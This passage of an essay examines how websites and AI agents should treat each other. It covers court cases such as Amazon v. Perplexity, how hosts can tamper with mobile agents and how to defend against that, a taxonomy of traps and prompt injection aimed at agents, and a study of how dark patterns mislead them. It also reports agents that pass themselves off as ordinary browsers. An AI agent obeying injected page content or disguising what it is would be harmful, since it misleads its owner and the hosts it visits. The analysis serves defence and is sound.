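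Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission. A missing signature shows nothing, since most requests, including those from people, have none. An agent with a bad reputation can also abandon its identity for a new one. Hosts could discourage this by giving unfamiliar signers a small allowance and raising it as they behave well.

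Vendors will sign their agents' requests if sites treat signed requests better. OpenAI's page about its signatures explains how to get its browser through firewalls and encourages sites to let verified requests reach their sign-in and checkout pages. But an agent that already passes for a human gets through without signing. Signing therefore gives an agent an advantage only to the extent that sites can catch the agents that hide, and in the FP-Agent test Cloudflare missed six out of seven.

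## May a host turn an agent away?

A site that can recognise an agent can also refuse it, but it is less clear whether the site should be free to refuse an agent acting for one of its own customers. American courts have dealt with versions of this dispute since 2000, starting with a case about a crawler that no customer had sent.

### eBay and the auction crawler

Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search many auction sites at once. It used a crawler to fill its own database of auctions. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the crawler eventually visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. At times it made up between 1.11 and 1.53 per cent of the requests eBay received and between 0.70 and 1.10 per cent of the data eBay transferred.

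eBay did not object to every kind of visit. According to SCL's *Trespass on the Web*, it had asked Bidder's Edge during licence negotiations to search eBay only when a user made a query. Bidder's Edge crawled the site and compiled its own lists instead. When eBay blocked its addresses, it came back through a proxy server, which hid where the requests came from.

eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. As Brazier, Oskamp and colleagues explain in *Are mobile agents outlawed processes?* (2003), eBay had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally interfered with its computers without permission, and that this had caused damage. The court accepted both points. The site was open to the public, but only on conditions, and eBay explicitly told automated visitors to stay out. As for damage, it was enough that the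 crawler took up capacity that eBay could have used itself. The judge, Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc*, barred Bidder's Edge from querying eBay with any automated program unless eBay agreed in writing. One such crawler was hardly a threat to eBay, but 20 of them would have added about 30 per cent to its traffic, and the judge was worried that others would follow.

Other companies that collected auction listings thought eBay was exaggerating. In *Are Intelligent E-Commerce Agents Partners or Predators?*, the head of one such company, Ruby Lane, says that its agents made up only 0.025 per cent of eBay's traffic and slowed down when eBay was busy. He adds that his site took over some of eBay's searches, while the sales still happened on eBay. The article points out that eBay could still lose sellers, who choose it because the buyers are there. If buyers can find every auction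 through one search site, sellers may move to whichever auction house charges the lowest commission. That would hurt eBay but help sellers, and it has nothing to do with the condition of eBay's computers.

In 2003 the California Supreme Court limited this use of trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Hamidi had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of Intel's employees. As Pattison and colleagues recount, the court rejected Intel's claim because he had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. The eBay judge was a federal judge applying California law, which the state's highest court has final authority to interpret. A host in California that relies on trespass therefore now needs evidence that an agent harms its machines or is likely to. A heavy crawler might still cause such harm, but John's agent would not by asking one shop for one price.

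### Stopping a program that is already running

Brazier and colleagues wrote about the older kind of agent, which runs on the host's computer. They asked whether the computer's owner may do anything to such a program. The international Convention on Cybercrime makes it an offence to delete or alter data intentionally and "without right", and an administrator can hardly stop a program without doing one of these. So if there is no contract, whether stopping the agent is lawful depends on when the administrator has that right. Owners may normally remove what they like from their own machines, but this owner let the agent in and may have led its user to expect that it could finish.

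They looked at the eBay case and at a Dutch dispute between XS4ALL, an internet provider, and ABFAB, a company that sent advertising to its subscribers. In 2002 an Amsterdam court of appeal decided that owning the computers did not by itself entitle XS4ALL to block the mail. The court reasoned that XS4ALL offered a public service, so the public had to be able to email its subscribers.

Brazier and colleagues concluded that whether a host may turn an agent away depends on the circumstances. It matters whether the host stated conditions that the agent or its user could recognise, and whether the agent broke them. It also matters whether the agent does damage or takes up capacity that others need, how severe the host's response is, and how public and important the service is. They also argue that the law requires the mildest measure that works. A host could give the agent less processor time,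 restrict its permissions or isolate it before sending it home with its data, and would kill it only if nothing milder was enough.

The Dutch Supreme Court reversed the XS4ALL decision in 2004 and let the provider rely on its property rights, so the argument has less legal support than it did when the paper was written. I would not say that the ethical case for it is weaker.

The case for using the mildest measure that works does not depend on who won that lawsuit. It also applies to language-model agents, although most of them do not run on the host, so the host has no program to terminate. A shop can slow such an agent down, let it read but not buy, or ask its owner to confirm a purchase before banning it.

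### Who entered Amazon's store?

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation.

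Amazon had a strong precedent, described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. A company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is then breaking the law. The trial judge in the Amazon case reasoned in the same way and barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon on 9 March 2026, because customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

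On 4 August the court cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* shows that much of the decision depended on the route the messages took. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the store, and the user's computer carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court read "access" as entering the computer system and decided that only a person or company can do that, not software. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

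McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that another reason for the judges' decision was their fear that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it consisted largely of claims that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

The route an agent's requests take is a reasonable test for a law about breaking into computers, but a poor guide to who is responsible for a purchase. John gives the same instruction whether the browser runs on his laptop or in a vendor's data centre, and the same model may choose the camera in either case. But Cooley warns that an agent carries a greater legal risk if it does not use its owner's computer as a relay, which could affect cloud browsers such as the one in ChatGPT Work.

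The court limited its decision to the facts before it and to the federal law and its Californian equivalent. The result might be different if the vendor had more control over its agent, or if the agent had more autonomy. Amazon could still bring claims under contract or tort law, and a footnote in the decision preserves its power to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon has claims against Perplexity's users, if they are the ones who access Amazon. He is uneasy about letting websites create legal traps for people who have not read the terms, but also asks why the law should ignore a host's clear wishes.

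### What Amazon did next

The ruling made it harder for Amazon to treat agents' vendors as hackers, but it did not give agents a right to enter Amazon's store. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused another request to restore the ban. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

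According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which it keeps in secure storage. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Under that wording, the customer, who made the contract with Amazon, is the one who breaches it.

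On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which relied more on contract law. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. By 1 December she had removed parts of the lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

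Congress could settle the question of access directly. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give people the right to appoint an agent on a large platform "on the same terms as a user". A large platform is one with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon and Google*. Warner introduced the bill in July.

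### Does an agent inherit its owner's access?

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose that an agent should inherit the access of the human it represents, "no more, no less". If anyone may read a page for free, anyone's agent may too. If Maria subscribes to a newspaper, her agent may read it without a second subscription. She may not copy a million pages for resale, so her agent may not either.

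Bandara and colleagues make exceptions for collecting material to train commercial models and for serving content to many users at once, because no human does anything comparable. Both would need new rules and probably payment. For everything else, they want sites to limit the rate of requests instead of blocking agents. Each request would state which system the agent is, whom it represents and how the page will be used, and the site would set its limit accordingly.

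A site would have trouble checking the last of these. Bandara and colleagues suggest signing the agent's identity, but a signature does not stop a vendor from writing "personal use" and then training a model on the page. The second exception may also be much broader than it looks, because the big vendors regularly reuse a page for several customers, which is arguably a way of serving many users at once. If so, the principle does not clearly cover some of the most popular services.

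Pattison and colleagues start from a similar idea but say more about what hosts may ask in return. Their principle of delegation creates a strong presumption that people may use an agent wherever they have access themselves. They compare blocking an agent to blocking a person who makes medical decisions for a patient, which also blocks the patient's own authority. Transparency requires agents to identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them, without necessarily naming that person, and requires hosts to disclose which agents they block and why.

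Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a host needs evidence of a concrete risk before restricting an agent. The restriction must reduce that risk, milder measures must be insufficient, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy can be good reasons. So can protecting places meant for humans, such as support groups, though Pattison and colleagues regard these as exceptional. Keeping customers locked in or protecting a platform's own agent from competition is not a good reason.

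### The hosts' case

Hosts' first argument for turning agents away is that the computers are their property and they pay for them. American competition law also does not generally oblige a company to help its rivals. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Pattison and colleagues reply that websites cannot usually dictate how people view a page, since the law protects screen readers and ad blockers.

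Hosts also cite security, the cost of extra traffic and their responsibility to customers. For publishers, the main issue is income. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association, told the Ninth Circuit that news organisations need to control access to their content to remain financially viable. But ACLU (2026) warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools. Perplexity argued that Amazon's real concern was advertising. According to FindLaw, Amazon denied this and said it was concerned about a "degraded shopping experience".

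### One agent buys one camera

Suppose John's agent buys a camera from a large online shop where he has an account. Under the proxy principle, the shop should let it in because John could buy the camera himself. Pattison and colleagues would agree, as long as the agent identifies itself.

Most of the hosts' arguments are weak in this case. The agent adds hardly any load, and although the shop misses a chance to show John some advertisements, it makes a sale. Property rights may allow the shop to refuse the agent, but they don't give it a reason to.

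Security is a better reason to turn an agent away. An agent logged in as John can see his address and spend his money, and a prompt injection in a product review could make it act against his interests. The shop may then have to deal with the refund. But the shop could ask John to confirm the order, or accept a delegation token so that the agent never needs his password. A complete ban would fail the test of necessity if one of these measures worked.

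The shop could say that it is protecting John from a bad agent, and he may know little about what the vendor collects. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports a lawsuit in which Comet users allege that the browser recorded the sites they visited after they had told it not to. That is a good reason to warn customers but a weaker reason to overrule them, especially for a shop that also gains when they browse its pages in person.

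The shop can fairly demand that the agent identify itself, if only to distinguish it from a thief who has stolen John's password. But if the shop bans all agents, an honest one gains nothing by identifying itself. The requirement is therefore a fair bargain only if agents get some right of access in return. This right matters most on very large platforms. If a small camera shop turns John's agent away, he can easily go elsewhere, so the law has less reason to interfere.

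### A million agents compare prices

Suppose a million people want the same camera, and each sends an agent to read ten pages at each of 20 shops. Every shop receives ten million requests. If the same people had browsed for themselves, and each had read five pages at three of the shops, the average shop would have received 750,000. The agents produce about 13 times the traffic, but the shops sell no more cameras.

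The proxy principle does not work well for this case. No agent does anything its owner may not do, and a limit of, say, 20 pages per agent would not stop any of them. Shops could handle human shoppers because people are slow and get bored, but an agent has its owner's access without either limit. A shop needs to limit the total load, for example by capping all requests from one vendor or serving human customers first. Proportional restriction allows this if the shop can show that the load is a problem.

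If a vendor read each page once and shared it, the 20 shops would receive a total of 200 requests instead of 200 million. But this is close to what Bidder's Edge did, and it falls under the second exception to the proxy principle. eBay had wanted Bidder's Edge to run a search for each user's query. At one request per query, that would have put less load on eBay than the crawler did only if there were fewer than 100,000 queries a day. So agents that act for one person at a time do not always put less load on a server, and a host that objects to shared copies usually needs a reason other than load.

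Past complaints about load also need careful reading. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user, but they also cite an estimate that crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. A host that blocks John's agent because of those crawlers is blocking it for traffic it didn't cause.

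Advertising matters more with a million agents, though mostly to publishers. The shops still sell their cameras, whereas a newspaper may get nothing when an agent reads an article. Bandara and colleagues cite figures from mid-2025 in which Google's crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while Anthropic's read 73,000. These figures are for crawlers, not personal agents, but they explain why publishers are suspicious. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising justifies a ban, since people may already use ad blockers, but a newspaper can survive some readers blocking advertisements more easily than a readership made up mostly of agents. Pattison and colleagues do accept restrictions based on cost if advertising collapses before publishers find other income, such as small payments from agents, which seems a better answer than the comparison with ad blockers.

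Amazon's comparison with delivery apps is also more convincing at this scale. A vendor that compares prices for a million people, keeps copies of the pages and perhaps takes commissions is running a business on other companies' data, and those companies can reasonably ask for terms. They would have less reason to complain that agents make it too easy to find a lower price. A shop could remove most of the load by publishing its prices in a single file for agents to read. If it refuses because it dislikes price comparison, it can hardly cite the traffic on its ordinary pages as a reason to keep every agent out.

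## What does a host owe an agent that visits it?

If a shop turns John's agent away, he misses only that shop's price. A host that admits an agent and then cheats it can do more damage, because the owner will act on whatever the agent brings back. Jansen and Karygiannis wrote in 1999 that an arriving agent expects its host to carry out its requests faithfully, share resources fairly and keep any agreement about quality of service. They add that a host should protect visiting agents from one another, keep its logs of their activities confidential, and warn them when it is too busy to provide the expected service.

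One classification divides the threats to a mobile-agent system into four classes. An agent may attack its host, for instance by using up processor time. An agent may attack another agent, perhaps by posing as a well-known shop to get a card number. A host may attack an agent. Outsiders may attack the system, for example by intercepting an agent's purchase order and resending it several times.

Hosts can defend themselves reasonably well against agents by checking their permissions, keeping them apart from other agents and running them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited powers. Encryption protects agents in transit. Agents are hardest to protect from the host itself, which has to read an agent's code to run it and can alter everything the agent carries. Yee (1997) wrote in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that under the standard approaches software agents have "no hopes of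 keeping cryptographic keys secret" from a malicious server. Jansen and Karygiannis likewise thought that an agent might detect such an attack but could not prevent it. NIST has since withdrawn their report as outdated, but programs still depend on the machines that run them.

### An agent and four airlines

Suppose Maria sends a mobile agent to collect fares from four airlines, and the third airline alters the fares already collected so that its own looks better. *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, 2004) describes this kind of tampering. *Security for Mobile Agents*, an early paper on the subject, also uses competing airlines as an example.

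| Airline | Real offer | Offer the agent brings home |
|---|---|---|
| First | $520 | $620 |
| Second | $480 | $590 |
| Third | $550 | $550 |
| Fourth | $570 | $570 |

Maria buys from the third airline and overpays by $70. The agent's author may have signed its code, but that signature does not cover data the agent collects on its way. Even if Maria later learns the second airline's real fare, she cannot tell whether the third or fourth airline changed the agent's record of it.

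A host can also do harm without altering anything. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of a host that sees an agent talking to a travel agency, works out that the agent's owner will soon be away, and tells burglars.

### Sealing the offers

Maria's agent could carry each offer in a form that later hosts cannot read or secretly change. Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998) proposed a family of methods for this in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*. In the main version, each airline encrypts its offer so that only Maria can read it, then signs the result. The signed entry also contains a hash that ties it to the earlier entries and to the airline the agent will visit next. The third airline sees scrambled text instead of $480. If it changes the text, the second airline's signature no longer matches, and Maria notices when the agent returns.

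Two airlines working together can still remove an offer. The first airline writes a new entry that names the third as the next stop, and the third discards the second airline's entry. Maria receives an unbroken chain in which the best fare is the first airline's $520. The first airline can pay the third for its help.

Later researchers tried to stop this by having the previous host countersign each host's entry. Zhou and colleagues found that this failed when an agent's route looped back to a host it had just visited, so their version also makes each host check that the previous two hosts were different. On Maria's route the two airlines would now fail, because the first airline's new entry would need a countersignature from Maria's own computer, which signs only once. On a longer route, three conspirators could still remove offers. The method also reduces privacy somewhat, since each airline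 learns which two hosts the agent visited last.

Sealed offers are enough if the agent only has to bring fares home, but less useful if it has to buy the ticket. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003), in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, point out that the agent must not be able to read the sealed data, because then the host could read it too. The agent therefore cannot compare fares along the way.

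### Checking the host's work

Vigna proposed that each host keep a log, called an execution trace, of what an agent does there. The host signs the steps that depend on outside information, such as a fare, and hands over a hash of the log so that it cannot rewrite the log later. If Maria becomes suspicious, she can ask for the full log and rerun the agent on her own computer with the same inputs. The third airline could not produce a log in which an agent that works correctly changes $480 to $590.

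But Maria has to suspect something first, and she may not, because the altered fares all look plausible. The hosts must store long logs in case someone asks for them, and repeating the work uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Claessens and colleagues add that a host can run an agent several times with different inputs and present only the log of the run that suited it best. A log also can't show whether a host lied to the agent about its own fares.

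### Trusted hardware

A host could also install a sealed processor that its own staff cannot read or tamper with. Maria's agent would travel in encrypted form, and only the processor would hold the key. The third airline could store the agent and send it fares, but could not read it. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán described such a system in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (1998) and complained that researchers rarely define "trust".

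That complaint also applies to the hardware. Maria no longer has to trust the airline with her agent's contents, but she has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Claessens and colleagues thought the equipment too expensive for many uses and noted that determined attackers have extracted secrets even from smart cards. Every airline would also have to install it, and an airline with a lot to hide would have little reason to do so. The airline could still switch off even a perfect processor.

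### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin argued that software alone could hide an agent's calculations from its host. In their scheme, the owner encrypts a function, the host runs it on its own data without learning what the function is, and the owner decrypts the result.

Suppose Maria wants the agent to add $20 to the fare for each hour of travel, but does not want airlines to know how much she values her time. She chooses a secret number, 1,009, and disguises 20 as 20 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,083. The third airline's flight costs $550 and takes nine hours, so its computer calculates 550 + 9 × 7,083 = 64,297. Maria divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 730, which is the same as 550 + 9 × 20. The airline has done the calculation without seeing the 20. Real schemes are much harder to break than this one, which anyone could undo by guessing the 20,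 subtracting it from 7,083 and factoring the result.

Sander and Tschudin's method worked for polynomials, which are sums of products. Craig Gentry constructed the first scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009, but such schemes are still much slower than ordinary computing.

The host must not see the decrypted answer. If the airline could see it, it could try a nine-hour and a ten-hour flight at the same fare and learn from the totals, 730 and 750, that the agent adds 20 for each hour. Claessens and colleagues therefore report that an agent which has to show its host a result needs help from a third party or from trusted hardware.

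Encrypted functions alone also do not protect the earlier offers from being changed. Suppose the agent carries the second airline's $480 offer encoded in the same way, as 480 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,525. The third airline cannot read the offer, but it can add 110 to the encoded number, and Maria will decode the result as 590. A host that can calculate with hidden numbers can also change them, so the offers would still need signatures.

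The idea may be more useful for letting an agent sign a purchase. Claessens and colleagues describe a signing function that always includes the owner's conditions in the order and does not reveal the owner's private key. If Maria sets a limit of $600, the third airline cannot commit her to a $5,000 ticket, though it can still ask for $599 when it would have accepted $550.

### Traps for agents that read

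With a language-model agent, the third airline can no longer rewrite the other fares, but it might falsely claim on its own pages that those fares leave out a large fee. If the agent believes this, Maria again gets a false comparison.

The duties from 1999 need some adapting for such agents. Faithful execution now means, for example, that a button marked "reserve" makes a reservation without adding insurance. Fair sharing means that a site should be open about slowing agents down, and keeping agreements includes honouring quoted fares.

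*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) collects ways web content can mislead or take over a visiting agent, and sorts them by what they target.

| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Software reads material that people do not see on the page |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording leads the agent to a conclusion without giving it an order |
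| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | The agent stores false information and relies on it later |
| Behavioural control | Action | Instructions make the agent misuse its powers, for example by revealing private data |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A signal makes many similar agents react at once, as in a rush for the same cheap seats |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | The agent's output leads a tired or trusting person to approve something harmful |

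Several of these classes can involve prompt injection. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, hidden instructions on 280 web pages changed 15 to 29 per cent of the summaries that language models wrote, depending on the model. In another, simple injections partly took control of agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, but the attackers achieved their full goal much less often.

The evidence is thinner for the last two classes, which the paper calls more theoretical. However, Franklin wrote on social media that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. Both statements could be true, but laboratory demonstrations don't show how often real hosts set these traps.

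A stranger can also leave a trap on a host's pages, for example in a review. The airline clearly should not set traps itself, and it seems reasonable to expect it to remove any it finds, as a shopkeeper mops up a spill that a customer caused.

Identifying themselves can be risky for agents, because a server that recognises an agent can trap it by sending a different page from the one people see, a practice known as cloaking. Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to disclose what they are would make this easier. An agent that signs its requests therefore helps dishonest hosts as much as honest ones. Hosts that want agents to identify themselves should at least promise not to use the information to deceive them.

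### How often do misleading pages work?

Many websites try to mislead people with dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices against their interests. These designs also affect agents, even when they were made only with people in mind. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) measured the size of this effect on agents.

The researchers built 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task had a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and one dark pattern that a careful visitor could avoid, such as a pre-ticked premium delivery option. Six agents, built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tried each task ten times. The researchers also recruited 200 people, who did not know about the dark patterns.

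On the artificial sites, the patterns worked on the agents in 60 to 79 per cent of attempts, depending on the agent, and on people in 31 per cent. On the copies of real sites, the figures were 55 to 71 per cent for agents and 33 per cent for people. Without the patterns, every agent completed at least 98 per cent of the tasks on the artificial sites, and none ended up with the unwanted result.

| Dark pattern | Example | Worked on agents (%) | Worked on people (%) |
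|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item already in the basket | 50–86 | 55 |
| Urgency | A countdown or "last chance" message | 50–88 | 23 |
| Misdirection | A confusingly worded question | 47–66 | 23 |
| Social proof | Doubtful claims that a product is popular | 60–94 | 18 |
| Obstruction | Extra steps that make cancelling hard | 86–100 | 44 |
| Forced action | An apparently compulsory subscription | 46–72 | 34 |

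The gap between people and agents is widest for social proof. People have learned to doubt a message saying that dozens of others are looking at the same flight, while most of the agents believed such claims. Sneaking is the exception, where people did slightly worse than the best agent.

The artificial tasks may exaggerate the problem, because Cuvin and colleagues made the patterns harder to avoid based on an agent's attempts. But they did only one round of this, and the results on real sites were not much lower. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do better.

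The study gives some reason not to count on that. In one family of models, the patterns worked on the smallest model about 40 per cent of the time and on the largest 74 per cent. But the smallest model completed only 12 per cent of its tasks, and in more than 40 per cent of its attempts it neither reached the goal nor fell for the pattern. It probably avoided some patterns only because it went off course before reaching them.

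Longer reasoning did not make either model more resistant to the patterns. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason at greater length, the rate at which the patterns worked on it rose from about 38 to 71 per cent, while its success rate rose only from 16 to 27 per cent. In one task, a pop-up urged visitors to secure a particular air fryer. When the model could reason only briefly, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought another air fryer. When it could reason for longer, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a sign that the product was good, and bought it. OpenAI's o3 did about equally badly however long it reasoned.

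Warning the agents about dark patterns reduced the patterns' effect by 12 per cent on average, and having a second model inspect each page reduced it by 29 per cent. Owners therefore cannot yet rely on their agents to resist, which makes the host's conduct more important. An airline would have a poor excuse if it said that its countdown was meant for people and that the agent misread the page, because the airline meant to mislead whoever read it.

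### May a host show agents something different?

Giving agents different content from human visitors is not wrong in itself. An airline might give agents a plain list of fares without pictures, which would save both sides work. The difficult cases are those where the difference leaves the agent's owner worse off.

Sellers may generally charge different customers different prices, so a higher fare for agents is not automatically unlawful, but deception is riskier. The US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission considers whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. If only Maria's agent saw the page, it is unclear whether the test is how a reasonable person would have read it or whether it was reasonable of her to send an agent. European Union law requires traders to tell consumers when they have used automated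 decision-making to personalise a price. A surcharge for all agents might not count as personalised, since it isn't based on anything about Maria herself. Franklin and colleagues want the law to distinguish content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations from content designed to take control of it, which they regard as a cyberattack.

Whether an airline can fairly charge agents more than people depends mostly on whether it is open about it. Suppose it charges people $480 and agents $500. It may have a respectable reason, since agents ignore the advertisements for hotels and better seats that help to keep fares low. If the page states the surcharge, Maria's agent can report it, and she can decide whether to book in person to save $20. If the airline hides the surcharge, she will believe that the fare is $500. Hiding it clearly fails Moor's test from the analysis of Clippy,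 because hardly any impartial person would accept a policy of secretly charging people more when they send a representative. An airline may keep quiet about the lowest fare it would accept, as bargainers do, but that is different from displaying a false fare.

A host has a better case for deceiving a crawler that ignores its rules and copies its pages for resale. It might feed the crawler invented pages to waste its time. But hosts often cannot tell such a crawler from an agent like Maria's, so someone who did nothing wrong may be given invented fares. Blocking the crawler or slowing it down is safer.

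### Is the wrong done to the agent or to its owner?

When the third airline changes the offers, Maria overpays by $70 and the second airline loses a sale. The agent itself is not harmed unless such programs have interests of their own, in which case the host might wrong it too. A host's duties to an agent are therefore mostly duties to the people who depend on the agent.

In their main experiment, Cuvin and colleagues exposed agents to dark patterns about 42,000 times. If deceiving an agent were a wrong in itself, the experiment would have needed a strong justification. But they ran the agents themselves on their own copies of websites, so no owner lost money, and the results may help protect owners in future.

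It also affects who has a right to complain. The second airline was honest and lost a customer, and refunding Maria's $70 would not make up for that loss.

Finally, a host still has a duty when an agent hides what it is, because the duty is to the agent's owner, and many owners do not know how their agent identifies itself. Someone who asks Grok about a fare, for example, probably does not know that its program poses as an ordinary browser. The airline may refuse to serve the program, but it should not give it a false fare, because the person who asked will believe it.

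## How can agents from different owners live by shared norms?

The airline that rewrote its rivals' fares broke a rule that all four airlines would probably have wanted the others to keep. Norms are shared rules about what the members of a community must, may or must not do. A company can program all its own agents to follow the same norms, but nobody can do this for a community whose agents have many owners. Researchers have therefore proposed fixing laws in advance, recording agents' commitments to one another, building institutions that check every message, and relying on reputation.

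### Laws fixed in advance

Drivers on a narrow road all keep to the same side, so they don't have to negotiate when they meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, wanted programs to have the same advantage. They had in mind a planned building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots programmed by different members of the department. Without shared rules, the robots would have to negotiate at every corner or keep appealing to a central controller.

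In their model, a social law is a list of pairs (*a*, *φ*), each of which forbids action *a* whenever condition *φ* is true. The designer chooses some "focal" states, situations that agents may need to get into or out of. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent in *s*₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach *s*₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. For mobile robots, a law that allows everything usually fails this test because the robots may collide, and a law that forbids all movement fails because they can't reach their destinations.

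Their main example is a group of robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares, where two robots collide if they are on the same square. If the robots cannot see one another, a safe law requires them all to move constantly along one closed route that snakes through every square. This is slow because, on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot that has just passed its next target needs 99 moves to get back to it.

Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can do better. Their law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and adds more complicated rules for the blocks between the streets. If an *n* by *n* grid has few robots for its size, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a 1,000-step trip would take about 3,000 steps, whereas on the snaking route it could take nearly a million.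 The robots can also still choose where to go and in what order.

Finding a useful law automatically is much harder than checking one. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. It is hard because an action may work reliably only if the law bans another action, which agents may need elsewhere, so the designer cannot decide on each ban separately. The problem becomes manageable if only a few actions can affect each state, there are few focal states, and agents can always travel between them by short, predictable routes. In any case, the designer has to solve it only once, before the agents start.

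A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes everyone obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that if agents have different designers, some might consider a law irrational. A robot has a reason to keep right when other robots do, because it will crash if it drives on the left. But a crawler can get more pages by ignoring Koster's limit of one page a minute. When agents have different owners, a law without enforcement is therefore likely to work only where breaking it also hurts the agent that breaks it.

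### Recording who owes what to whom

Suppose a shop's agent offers to send John a camera if he pays $400. Munindar Singh, who had criticised mobile agents with Huhns in 1997, treats such an offer as a social commitment. In the notation of Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, it has four parts:

C(shop, John, John pays $400, shop sends camera).

In this commitment, the shop is the debtor and John is the creditor. His payment is the condition, and once he pays, the shop must send him the camera.

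| Operation | In the camera sale |
|---|---|
| Create | The shop's agent makes the offer |
| Detach | John pays, so the shop now owes him the camera unconditionally |
| Discharge | The shop sends the camera |
| Cancel | The shop withdraws |
| Release | John lets the shop off |
| Delegate | A warehouse takes over the duty to send the camera |
| Assign | John passes his right to the camera to Maria |

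*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a shop that withdraws before John pays merely ends the commitment, while withdrawing afterwards violates it. If John fails to pay in time, the commitment expires. "Delegating" here means handing a duty to someone else, not an owner granting authority to an agent. In Singh's version, a shop that delegates its duty to a warehouse remains ultimately responsible for it.

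*An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999) treats obligations, taboos, conventions and pledges as kinds of commitment, and argues that we must judge a commitment by what happens in the world, not by what is in an agent's mind. This approach suits language-model agents well, because John can find out whether the camera arrived but not whether the shop's model "intended" to send it.

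The two sides may still disagree about whether a commitment exists. If the offer ends at noon, and John's payment leaves at 11:59 but arrives at 12:01, his agent will conclude that the shop owes him a camera, but the shop's agent will disagree. They need a common record, or at least a rule about whose clock counts. They also need someone to decide what happens after a violation, because a record alone does not get John his money back.

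### Institutions that check every message

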